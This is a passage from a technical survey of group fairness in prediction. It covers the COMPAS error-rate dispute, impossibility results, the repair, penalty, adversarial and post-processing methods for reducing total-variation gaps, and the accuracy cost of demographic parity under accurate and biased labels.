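ProPublica based its charge of bias on the fourth and fifth rows. Northpointe, the developer, pointed to rates like those in the sixth. *Response to ProPublica*, published by Northpointe's successor Equivant, maintains that the journalists chose statistics that did not account for the different base rates.

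Chouldechova showed how the two sets of figures are connected. In any group, false positives make up a share $(1-p)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$ of all people, where FPR is the false positive rate. True positives make up a share $p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})$, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with a positive label whom the tool rates low risk. If PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct, the ratio of false to true positives is $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$. Therefore

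$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and FNR unless the tool produces no false positives or no true positives. The factor $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base rate, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal PPV and equal FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, compared with an observed ratio of 1.9.

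This supports Equivant's point that unequal error rates do not by themselves prove a flaw in the score. Some disparity was unavoidable for a tool of this accuracy that came close to predictive parity. But the disparity can still be harmful, and its size depends on both the base rates and how well the tool separates people who reoffend from people who do not. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration crucial for a risk tool but think it may still be important to know that the tool fails the balance conditions.

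Forcing the two groups to match on one criterion would have severely affected others. Chouldechova calculated that, for Black defendants to have the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, the tool would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with the observed 28%. By the formula for predictive parity above, matching the white defendants' figures in both of the last two rows of the table would have meant rating 75% of Black defendants as higher risk instead of 59%. Their false positive rate would have risen to 63%. The racial disparity was therefore smaller than it would have been if the ratings had satisfied predictive parity.

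The difference in higher-risk ratings was 24.0 percentage points, nearly as large as the 24.5% TV gap Chouldechova measured for the full ten-point score. The usual cutoff therefore produces almost the largest gap that any decision rule based on the score alone could produce. If we split the 24.0 points by true label, as in the previous section, the difference in base rates contributes about 3 points directly. The other 21 come from higher ratings for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same outcome.

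She also applied the TV limit on average payoffs to the sentences of Black and white defendants with the same outcome. If a court gave 12 months to everyone rated higher risk and nothing to everyone else, then by the error rates in the table, Black defendants who were not rearrested would have received 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who were not rearrested.

Criminal history explains only part of the difference. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

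All of these calculations depend on the recorded outcomes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in constructing the dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates in the table are probably too high. The error also affected PPV but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

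The data record arrests, but the courts want to predict offences. According to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If Black offenders were more likely than white offenders to be caught, part of the difference in recorded base rates would reflect policing. A score calibrated to arrests would still have to reproduce that part, because the recorded base rates determine the lower limit on the gap.

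### How much the conflict matters in practice

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and several researchers argue that the theorem has made people too pessimistic. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners may be satisfied if false positive rates differ by 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. When the researchers allowed small differences, they found many combinations of error rates that made FPR, FNR and PPV each nearly equal across the two groups, even with moderately different base rates. Experiments on five real datasets supported this.

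A calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the base rates of repayment are 50% and 40%, and a lender accepts 70% of good payers in both groups. If it also accepts 11% of bad payers in the first group and 9% in the second, the accepted applicants repay at rates of 86% and 84%. The groups then differ by less than 3 percentage points on all three measures, although the lender's decisions are far from perfect. The stricter definition of predictive parity also compares refused applicants, who would have repaid at rates of 25% and 18%, a larger gap of 7 points.

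Part of Bell and colleagues' mathematical argument is less relevant because it replaces PPV with overall accuracy, which does not conflict with equal error rates in the same way. If a lender misclassifies 20% of good payers and 20% of bad payers in both groups, its accuracy is 80% in each group, whatever the base rates. Their analysis with PPV, which they had to carry out numerically, directly tests the impossibility theorem.

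They also found that it can be easier to satisfy all three criteria when there are few loans or places to give out, partly because low acceptance rates keep differences small. Suppose the lender in the running example accepts only 5% of each group, and 80% of those accepted repay. It then accepts 6.7% of good payers in group 1 and 10% of those in group 0. The difference is only 3.3 percentage points, but good payers in group 0 are one and a half times as likely to get a loan as those in group 1.

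*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a position paper, similarly concludes that the theoretical results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. It cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying supposedly incompatible criteria.

This is consistent with the theorem Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016, that if all three of their conditions hold approximately, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But at the tolerances people use, base rates can count as "nearly equal" and still differ substantially. With a relative error of 5% in each condition, their formula allows a difference of up to 0.32, and with an error of 1%, about 0.1.

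The bound on the equalised-odds gaps is more informative. For a calibrated score with $\tau=0.6$, at least one of the gaps must be 0.04 or more when base rates differ by 0.1, and 0.12 or more when they differ by 0.3. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about approximately fair features, which are the information a model uses to make its predictions. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive power. Optimism about keeping the gaps small is therefore reasonable when base rates are close, but much less so when they are far apart and the score is weak.

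Another option is to apply the two criteria to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. The credit-record example from the previous section shows that this is possible. The score that also uses group is calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts 80% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in both groups. The gap in acceptance rates is 0.1, which is below the floor of 0.2 because the floor applies only to the calibrated scores. The decisions violate predictive parity, since 80% of accepted applicants in group 1 repay and only 64% in group 0. The lender can publish its decisions but should be careful about passing on the scores, because their TV gap is 1.

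Most calibrated scores do not have this property. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise the error rates, but people with the same score then receive different decisions depending on their group.

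The book suggests choosing the criterion based on the decision. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second examination. For detention, the book favours equal false positive rates, because each false positive is a person detained who would not have offended. Calibration is essential for a clinical score if a doctor applies one threshold to all patients. This advice is hard to apply to COMPAS, because judges read the score as an estimate of risk and also use it to decide whom to detain.

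## Ways to reduce the gap

A developer can reduce the TV gap by changing the predictor's training data, its training procedure, or the scores it outputs. Most methods are designed to reduce the rate gap, the mean gap or the Wasserstein distance, and some of them leave the TV gap large or widen it.

### Repairing the records

Feature repair alters each person's record so that the records have nearly the same distribution in both groups. Further processing cannot increase the TV distance between the groups, so if repair reduces that distance to 0.05, every model that uses only the repaired records has a gap of at most 0.05.

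Del Barrio and colleagues move both groups to their Wasserstein barycentre, the common distribution that the records can reach with the smallest average squared movement. With a single feature such as income, this means averaging the two groups' incomes at each percentile, weighted by group size. Someone at the 30th percentile of their own group is assigned that average of the two 30th-percentile incomes. With several features, optimal transport pairs records across the groups to minimise the average squared distance within pairs, and each record moves to a point between itself and its partner.

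In real data the groups differ in size, so a record can have several partners. Averaging over the partners gives one repaired record per person, but the two repaired samples then differ. Del Barrio and colleagues instead split each record into weighted copies, one per partner, which makes the samples identical.

One test of repair with split records used five numerical features from the Adult census data to predict high income. With logistic regression, women's rate of positive predictions was half of men's, and the error rate was 20.6%. After repair, the rates were equal and the error rate was 20.8%. A random forest was more accurate before repair but lost more accuracy, with its error rate rising from 16.8% to 20.5%.

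To limit such losses, an earlier method moves each record only part of the way to the barycentre. This steadily reduces the Wasserstein distance but may not reduce the TV distance. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from \$20,000 to \$30,000 in one group and from \$70,000 to \$80,000 in the other. After each record moves 80% of the way, the ranges are \$40,000 to \$50,000 and \$50,000 to \$60,000. They still do not overlap, so income identifies the group as well as it did before.

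Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, which replaces each record with its fully repaired version with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They show that this makes the TV distance at most $1-\lambda$. The distance is exactly $1-\lambda$ times the original, because the repaired part has the same distribution in both groups and cancels. Raising the logistic model's ratio of positive rates to 0.8, allowing for sampling error, required $\lambda=0.3$ with random repair and gave an error of 20.7%. With partial movement, it required covering 55% of the distance and gave an error of 21.4%.

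### The total variation barycentre

Farokhi (2021), in *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, uses total variation both to limit the difference between the groups and to measure how much the repair alters the data. If $R_g$ is the distribution of records in group $g$ and $w$ is group 1's share of the population, the total variation barycentre is the distribution $Q$ that minimises

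$$w\,\mathrm{TV}(R_1,Q)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{TV}(R_0,Q).$$

Farokhi presents this distribution as the best compromise between the groups. When two groups differ in size, however, it is the larger group's distribution, because altering only the smaller group changes the fewest records. When the groups are the same size, any distribution that lies between the two groups' distributions at every point is equally good.

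The two barycentres lead to very different repairs. In the lending example, the total variation barycentre changes the scores of 20% of applicants, by 0.5 on average, while the Wasserstein barycentre changes those of 80%, by 0.125 on average.

Farokhi finds the repair by linear programming, but the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of possible records. Two features with 100 values each give 10,000 possible records and 200 million unknown probabilities. Farokhi demonstrates the repair on working hours and education in the Adult data, but gives limits on the loss of accuracy rather than the accuracy itself.

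Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, object to full repair. Making every classifier fair requires nearly identical group distributions, which they call "absurd". They require only that the best classifier be fair, however false positives and false negatives are weighted. Suppose that in group 1, good payers average 60 points on a test and bad payers average 50, while in group 0 the averages are 50 and 40. If base rates are equal and all four distributions have the same bell shape, the best classifier that uses group membership sets its threshold ten points lower for group 0 and accepts equal shares of both groups. The data need no repair by this standard, although a single threshold for everyone would produce a gap. This weaker standard is reasonable for a developer who trains the final model, but it does not protect against models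 that other firms build from the same data.

### Penalties in training

A penalty adds an estimate of the gap to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\times\text{estimated gap}.$$

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, and each step requires the slope of this sum. Counting how many people receive each score gives no useful slope, because a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the counts unchanged or makes them jump. The developer can instead use a kernel density estimate of the gap, which changes gradually with the parameters but has the same weaknesses here as in an audit.

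Liu and colleagues calculate their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from similarities between pairs of people's scores. If $a_{11}$ and $a_{00}$ are the average similarities within the groups and $a_{10}$ is the average similarity between them, the penalty is

$$\log a_{11}+\log a_{00}-2\log a_{10}.$$

A penalty near zero does not ensure a small TV gap. Suppose half of each group receives one common score. The rest of group 1 is spread evenly over 50 other scores, and the rest of group 0 over 50 different ones. The TV gap is 0.5. If only equal scores count as similar, the penalty is just 0.04, because the common score dominates all three averages.

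Penalizing the difference in average scores gives even less protection. In Han and colleagues' census experiment, it left the distributions with visibly different shapes.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces the formula for the gap with a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict a person's group from the predictor's output. Training alternates between updating the adversary to reduce its error and updating the predictor to increase that error while keeping its own predictions accurate. With the best possible adversary, this reduces the TV gap directly, because the lowest balanced error in predicting the group is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. A weaker adversary detects only part of the gap, so training removes only that part.

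Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* that if a feature has the same average in both groups, the best logistic regression for guessing the group gives it no weight. In the earlier spread-out example, both groups average 0.5, so a weak adversary such as logistic regression can do no better than chance, although the TV gap is 1. A penalty on average scores misses this gap for the same reason.

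The effect also appears in their tests on the Adult data, which measured how well different classifiers could predict gender from a model's internal representation of each person. For one representation, a logistic regression was right 69.5% of the time and a deep neural network 85.2%. If both figures are balanced accuracies, they imply TV distances of at least 0.39 and 0.70.

The paper's method uses no adversary. It pulls each group's representation towards the same bell-shaped distribution by comparing characteristic functions, which determine a distribution completely. A simpler version matches only the mean and variance. The paper describes this as sufficient for fair classification, but its proof concerns predicting group membership, not equal acceptance rates. Suppose 80% of group 1 have the value −0.5 and 20% have the value 2, while 80% of group 0 have the value 0.5 and 20% have the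 value −2. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but a threshold of 0 accepts 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0.

### A comparison of training methods

*FairSplit* divides the numbers that a neural network computes from each record into two sets. The classifier uses only the first set to make its prediction, and a penalty discourages any dependence between that set and the group. The second set captures information about the group.

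The researchers compared this method with eight others on the Adult data and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict whether someone had labelled the person attractive. Gender was the sensitive attribute in both. The table gives some of their results in percent, averaged over five runs. It omits the TV gap, which is always at least as large as the Kolmogorov distance.

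| Data and training | Average precision | Rate gap | Wasserstein | Kolmogorov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy alone | 76.7 | 19.4 | 18.7 | 36.6 |
| Adult, adversarial | 72.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| Adult, penalty on the largest rate gap | 73.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Adult, FairSplit | 72.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 19.8 |
| CelebA, accuracy alone | 84.5 | 52.8 | 35.9 | 53.4 |
| CelebA, adversarial | 84.9 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 46.8 |
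| CelebA, penalty on the largest rate gap | 80.6 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 22.3 |
| CelebA, FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 | 9.4 | 19.6 |

On the Adult data, FairSplit nearly eliminated the rate gap at the usual threshold but left a gap of 19.8 points at the worst threshold, so its TV gap is at least 0.198. The paper attributes this to scores clustering in a narrow range below 0.5. An organisation that moved its threshold into that range would bring back much of the disparity. Adversarial training was unstable on the same data, with an average rate gap of 6.1 points and a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

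For each method, the researchers reported the version with the smallest rate gap among those that kept at least 95% of the original average precision. Choosing by the TV gap instead might have produced a different ranking.

### Adjusting the output by linear programming

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still adjust its outputs. When there are finitely many outputs, the best adjustment for a given TV tolerance is the solution of a linear programme. Let $K_g(b\mid s)$ be the probability of changing score $s$ to output $b$ for a member of group $g$, let $c(s,b)$ be the expected cost of doing so, and let $w_g$ be the group's share of the population. The programme is

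$$\min_{K,d}\;\sum_g w_g\sum_{s,b}c(s,b)\,P_g(s)\,K_g(b\mid s)$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
&K_g(b\mid s)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_b K_g(b\mid s)=1,\\
&-d_b\le\sum_s K_1(b\mid s)P_1(s)-\sum_s K_0(b\mid s)P_0(s)\le d_b,\\
&\tfrac12\sum_b d_b\le\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The extra variable $d_b$ is an upper limit on the absolute difference between the groups' shares at output $b$. It replaces the absolute value in the TV formula, so every condition is linear in the unknowns and standard software can find the optimum. With four input scores and four output scores, there are only 36 unknowns.

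In the lending example, a threshold of 0.6 gives acceptance rates of 70% in group 1 and 30% in group 0, and 70% of decisions are correct. Suppose both kinds of mistake count equally and the lender wants a gap of at most 0.1 in its decisions. One optimal solution refuses everyone in group 1 who scores 0.6, which gives rates of 40% and 30%. Another accepts everyone in group 0 who scores 0.4, which gives 70% and 60%. In both cases 67% of decisions are correct, so accuracy alone does not determine whether the lender should reach near-parity by refusing more people or by accepting more.

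The lender could add the condition $K_1=K_0$, so that the adjustment depends only on the score. The programme remains linear, but in this example at most 55% of decisions would be correct. The lender could reach the same accuracy by replacing three quarters of its original decisions with coin tosses. Without the group label, the lender can reduce the gap after scoring only by discarding information that also predicts repayment.

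### Mapping quantiles to a shared distribution

The usual adjustment for continuous scores converts each score to its rank within the person's group, then maps that rank to a new score using the same curve for both groups. In the lending example, applicants at the 35th percentile score 0.6 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0. With groups of equal size and squared-error loss, both receive 0.4. The adjustment preserves the ranking within each group and, in theory, makes the two score distributions identical.

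*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to many other loss functions. The method fits a predictor for each group and converts its scores to ranks. It then pools the groups and fits the nondecreasing curve from rank to outcome that has the lowest loss. In tests on 1,994 US communities, it predicted quantiles of the violent crime rate with lower loss than an earlier fair method, while keeping the Kolmogorov distance low.

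The TV gap can be high even when the Kolmogorov distance is low. Suppose the developer estimates ranks from 500 people in group 1 and 400 in group 0. The possible ranks are multiples of 1/500 in group 1 and of 1/400 in group 0, and they coincide only at multiples of 1/100. If the shared curve rises throughout, the groups' outputs overlap by only about a fifth, so the TV gap is about 0.8 even though acceptance rates are nearly equal at every threshold. Sorting the ranks into 20 grades before applying the curve removes this effect and leaves only sampling error.

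### What "approximate" parity means in regression

Wang and colleagues allow the groups' predictions to differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance. For two groups and squared error, they derive rules for adjusting the difference between the groups' predictions at each rank. A limit on $W_1$ reduces every difference by the same amount and sets those smaller than that amount to zero. A limit on $W_2$ shrinks all differences by the same factor, and a limit on $W_\infty$ caps the large ones.

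These rules can increase the TV gap. If the $W_2$ rule halves every difference in the lending example, the Wasserstein distance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the Kolmogorov distance from 0.4 to 0.3, but the TV gap rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The TV gap rises because many applicants who had the same score as members of the other group move to new scores that only their own group receives. The result on post-processing does not apply here, because the rule treats equal scores differently depending on the group. A developer who has set a tolerance for the TV gap could instead use random repair on the scores, which gives each person the shared score with probability $\lambda$ and the original one otherwise.

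Charpentier and colleagues' version, which requires parity only at chosen thresholds or quantiles, does not limit the TV gap either. Being "approximately fair" in the sense these papers use therefore does not limit how well a model's output reveals a person's group.

Achieving parity by this measure can reduce accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 Californian adults from 2018 census data. Before adjustment, the average difference in predictions between White and non-White adults at the same rank was 0.187, or roughly 20% of income, and the model explained 58.2% of the variance in log income. An adjustment that aimed at exact parity cut the difference by more than 90% on new data and lowered the explained variance by 0.8 percentage points. When White, Black and Asian adults were treated as three separate groups, the largest gap was always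 between Black and Asian adults, so comparing each group only with the White majority would have missed it.

### When the method needs to know the group

Feature repair, quantile mapping and the linear programme with group-specific rules require each person's group membership for every new case. Penalties, adversaries and FairSplit require it only in training, after which the same rule can apply to everyone.

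Whether a method uses group membership to make predictions or only in training matters in American law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Mapping each racial group's test scores to a shared distribution is such an adjustment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders, with narrow exceptions, from treating applicants differently because of race or sex. A method that uses the group only in training applies the same rule to everyone, which lowers the legal risk. Some risk remains because the developer still chose the rule with its effect on the groups in mind.

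There are also practical obstacles. A lender that has to guess applicants' race applies the wrong adjustment whenever it guesses wrong. Suppose the lender in the example accepts 50% of each group, by accepting only a third of group 1's applicants who score 0.6 and also accepting two thirds of group 0's applicants who score 0.4. If it guessed wrong for 20% of each group, the gap would be 0.13 instead of zero. Sinigaglia and colleagues also raise a privacy concern, because a system that needs sensitive data for every decision must keep collecting it.

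How well training works also depends on the quality of the group labels. In the CelebA experiment, *FairSplit* reports that the rate gap rose from 18.3 to 28.0 points when 30% of the gender labels were missing, still far below the original 52.8. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the improvement disappeared.

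## What parity costs in accuracy, and when it is justified

If two groups have different base rates, a rule that accepts equal shares of both must be wrong about some people. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how good the predictor is and whether it may use group membership. If the recorded labels are biased, requiring parity can even increase accuracy.

### A lower bound on errors

Let $a_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the lender accepts, and let $e_g$ be its error rate, the share of the group for whom the decision differs from the label. If 60% of a group would repay and the lender accepts only 50%, it refuses at least 10% wrongly, however well it chooses. In general $e_g\ge|a_g-p_g|$, and adding the two groups gives

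$$e_1+e_0\;\ge\;|p_1-a_1|+|a_0-p_0|\;\ge\;|p_1-p_0|-|a_1-a_0| .$$

The last term is the TV gap of the decisions. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal acceptance rates, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. This quantifies the objection by Hardt and colleagues that parity rules out a perfect predictor.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the same inequality, along with a version for neural networks that replaces the gap in decisions with the TV distance between the groups' internal representations. That version is weaker for any one classifier, because computing decisions from the representations cannot increase the distance between the groups, but it covers every classifier that uses those representations.

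Yeom and Tschantz prove that a predictor with exact parity can have an accuracy, averaged over the two groups, of at most 1 minus half the TV distance between the groups' distributions of true qualities. For a yes-or-no quality, this is the bound above divided by two. Their theorem also covers qualities with more than two categories, and they show that a rule reaching the limit always exists. The rule predicts everyone's true quality in one group, then assigns the same share of people to each category in the other group while getting as many people right as possible. Applying it requires already knowing everyone's true quality.

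For ordinary predictors, the bound is often far below the actual error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bound could be large in criminal justice, but base rates in the COMPAS data differ by only 12 percentage points. Equal rates of higher-risk ratings would therefore mean an error rate of at least 6% for one group. The actual ratings were wrong for about 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants.

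### The cost in the lending example

The most accurate rule in the lending example accepts everyone who scores 0.6 or more and is right 70% of the time. To equalise acceptance rates, the lender must reject some group 1 applicants who score 0.6, accept some group 0 applicants who score 0.4, or do both. Each change lowers a decision's chance of being right from 60% to 40%. The acceptance rates are 40 points apart and the groups are equally large, so the lender changes 20% of all decisions. Accuracy falls by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, to 66%.

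| Rule | Acceptance rate, group 1 | Acceptance rate, group 0 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.6 for everyone | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Equal rates, using score and group | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Equal rates, using the score alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect foresight | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Perfect foresight with equal rates | 50% | 50% | 90% |

The rule in the second row has a threshold of 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0, with a lottery among applicants exactly at the threshold. Any common rate from 40% to 60% gives the same accuracy.

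In the earlier linear programme, a lender that may not use group membership does much worse. Each score predicts repayment exactly as strongly as it predicts membership of group 1, so any rule that uses only the score is right with probability $\tfrac12$ plus half its acceptance gap, which falls to $\tfrac12$ at exact parity. Real records usually contain some information about repayment that is unrelated to group, so the loss is rarely total.

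Better prediction can increase the accuracy lost to parity. A lender that predicts every outcome correctly needs to change only 10% of its decisions, but each change turns a correct decision into a wrong one, so it loses 10 points of accuracy instead of 4.

Parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Rychener and colleagues describe two groups in which 80% of people have one kind of record and 20% have another. For these records, the chances of a positive label are 40% and 90% respectively in group 1, and 55% and 30% in group 0. Both base rates are 50%, but the most accurate rule accepts 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0. If the groups are equally large, equalising the acceptance rates lowers the highest possible accuracy from 62% to 59%, although the lower bound on errors is zero.

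Zhao and Gordon measured the loss in accuracy on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They used adversarial training and gradually increased the adversary's weight. The last column is the bound from the start of this section. All figures except the weights are percentages.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Rate gap | Lower bound on the sum |
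|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Raising the weight to 5 cut the rate gap by five sixths and increased the overall error by only 0.9 points. Raising it further to 50 barely reduced the gap but added another 3.5 points of error. The published figures imply that the error rate for women at that weight was about 12.4%, which is worse than predicting a low income for every woman. Most of the loss in the last row therefore came from the training method, not parity itself.

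Zhao and Gordon also prove a result in parity's favor. If the groups' representations have similar distributions, their error rates must also be similar, provided that the labels are nearly free of noise and the best rule is nearly the same for both groups. Those conditions probably did not hold in the census data, since the difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 to 11.2 percentage points.

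### When the recorded label is biased

These calculations treat the recorded label $Y$ as the truth, but it may differ from $Y^*$, the quality that matters. A university might care about intellectual potential but have data only on grades. If the grades understate one group's potential, a predictor can lose accuracy on $Y$ and gain it on $Y^*$.

Rychener and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size. Half of each group has a strong record and half has a weak one.

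| People | Truly qualified | Qualified according to the labels | Best rule for the labels | Rule with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong record | 70% | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| Group 1, weak record | 30% | 30% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Group 0, strong record | 70% | 40% | Refuse | Accept |
| Group 0, weak record | 30% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |

The rule that best predicts the labels accepts half of group 1 and no one in group 0. Its error is 35% on the labels and 40% on true quality. The rule with parity accepts everyone with a strong record, and its error is 40% on the labels and 30% on true quality. Someone who evaluated both rules on the recorded data would conclude that parity lowers accuracy by 5 points, although it raises accuracy on true quality by 10 points.

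Parity corrects only how many people the lender accepts from group 0, so the gain depends on which people the rule accepts. The labels in group 0 contain no information about who is qualified, so a rule that accepted the group's weak records and refused its strong ones would also have equal acceptance rates and an error of 40% on the labels. Its error on the true quality would be 50%, which is worse than without parity. A developer can exclude this rule by requiring that identical records be treated the same way in both groups.

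The example works because the two groups have the same distribution of true chances. Rychener and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the most accurate predictor of the true quality satisfies parity even without a parity constraint, if that predictor is unique. Imposing parity on biased data then adds correct information that is missing from the labels. They cite evidence that this often improves accuracy in practice, but stress that it does not always.

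*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) makes a stronger argument for a special case. It assumes that the best rule for the true labels satisfies parity and that each person's record makes their true label nearly certain. If biased training data can only make a rule too lenient towards one group and too strict towards the other, any resulting error raises the first group's acceptance rate or lowers the second's. The rates can therefore match only if the rule makes the same decisions as the best rule.

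Another approach builds the assumption into the model. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (2020) treats recorded labels as distorted versions of hidden labels that satisfy parity, and estimates the hidden ones. The method predicted the hidden labels accurately in synthetic data, where they were known. Its accuracy can't be checked this way in real data, where the hidden labels are unknown. According to the paper, the method's fairness guarantees hold only if the model describes the data well.

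### When one group's records are uninformative

Rychener and colleagues also show how parity can do harm. In the earlier example of job candidates, college grades predict skill only for younger candidates. Older candidates' skill depends on work experience, which the employer has not recorded, so the best prediction for every older candidate is 1/2.

Exact parity requires the older candidates' predictions to be as spread out as the younger ones'. If $x$ is the grade on a scale from 0 to 1 and $q$ is the share of younger candidates, the best prediction with parity is

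$$\tfrac12+q\left(x-\tfrac12\right)$$

for everyone. With equally large groups, predictions run from 0.25 to 0.75 in both. An older candidate with excellent grades gets a prediction of nearly 0.75 and one with poor grades gets nearly 0.25, although their grades are unrelated to their skill. The mean squared error rises from 1/24 to 1/16. If the prediction sets a salary, older candidates' pay becomes a lottery, and Rychener and colleagues find it fairer to give them all the same prediction.

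This objection is strong when the output is a salary, but weaker when it decides who gets a scarce job. An employer that hired only candidates with predictions above 0.8 would take a fifth of the younger candidates and none of the older ones, however skilled. With parity, the employer would hire a fifth of the older candidates, but would choose them by an irrelevant grade. Neither outcome is satisfactory, and the real remedy is to collect data on work experience. Skill has the same distribution in both groups, so a perfect predictor would satisfy parity without losing accuracy.

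### Two worldviews

Parity can correct an error or create one, depending on how the recorded label relates to the true quality, which cannot be determined from the data alone. Yeom and Tschantz compare two assumptions about this relationship, or worldviews, that Friedler and colleagues introduced in 2016. The first, "We're all equal," is that the true quality has the same distribution in both groups. The second, "What you see is what you get," is that the recorded label is the true quality.

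They connect these worldviews to fairness criteria through disparity amplification, which occurs when a predictor's outputs differ more between the groups than the true quality does:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{outputs})>\mathrm{TV}(\text{true qualities}).$$

In their view, a worldview supports a criterion if it rules out amplification and still permits a perfect predictor. Under the worldview that all groups are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so any gap in outputs is amplification and only demographic parity avoids it. A perfect predictor also satisfies parity, so this worldview supports it. Under the worldview that the labels are accurate, equalised odds meets both conditions, as the ceiling in an earlier section implies. Predictive parity and calibration do not prevent amplification under either worldview.

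Equalised odds loses its guarantee when the labels are biased, as in the earlier example of faulty repayment records. It can then also hold on the recorded labels while the true error rates differ between groups. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but police catch 75% of reoffenders in group 1 and 50% in group 0. A tool that flags 80% of people with a recorded offence and 20% of everyone else, in both groups, satisfies equalised odds on the records. But among people who actually reoffend, it flags 65% in group 1 and 50% in group 0.

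Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often exactly true, and propose a compromise in which a share $\alpha$ of the recorded difference is real. The corresponding test is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{outputs})\le\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(\text{recorded labels}).$$

This gives a reason for choosing a particular tolerance $\varepsilon$, which most uses of the TV gap lack. If the recorded base rates differ by 0.2 and half of the difference is real, the gap should be at most 0.1. A lender that required exact parity could then be right at most 95% of the time, averaged over the two groups, while one that allowed a gap of 0.2 could amplify the true difference. The value of $\alpha$ would have to come from social research and public debate. People who disagree about parity may therefore have to argue about $\alpha$ instead, but evidence about policing, schooling or lending can at least inform that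 argument.

The paper argues that avoiding amplification is neither sufficient for fairness nor always necessary. A predictor that avoids it can still make more mistakes about one group or reach its outputs in an unacceptable way, and a policy that corrects past wrongs might deliberately favour a group that has suffered them. Some goals, such as adequate representation, do not concern any quality of individuals. The paper recommends treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, and offers no algorithm for removing amplification because that would treat "the symptom rather than the cause".

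They also warn that enforcing parity can itself be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that had discarded the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance.

### Parity alongside unfair treatment

Dwork and colleagues give three cases in which acceptance rates match but individuals have an obvious complaint.

A hiring rule can satisfy parity and still reduce utility. Suppose one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the opposite. An employer that looks for talent among finance students may hire equal shares of both groups but get less talented people from the first group. An employer that knew about this difference and took group membership into account could keep parity and hire better people.

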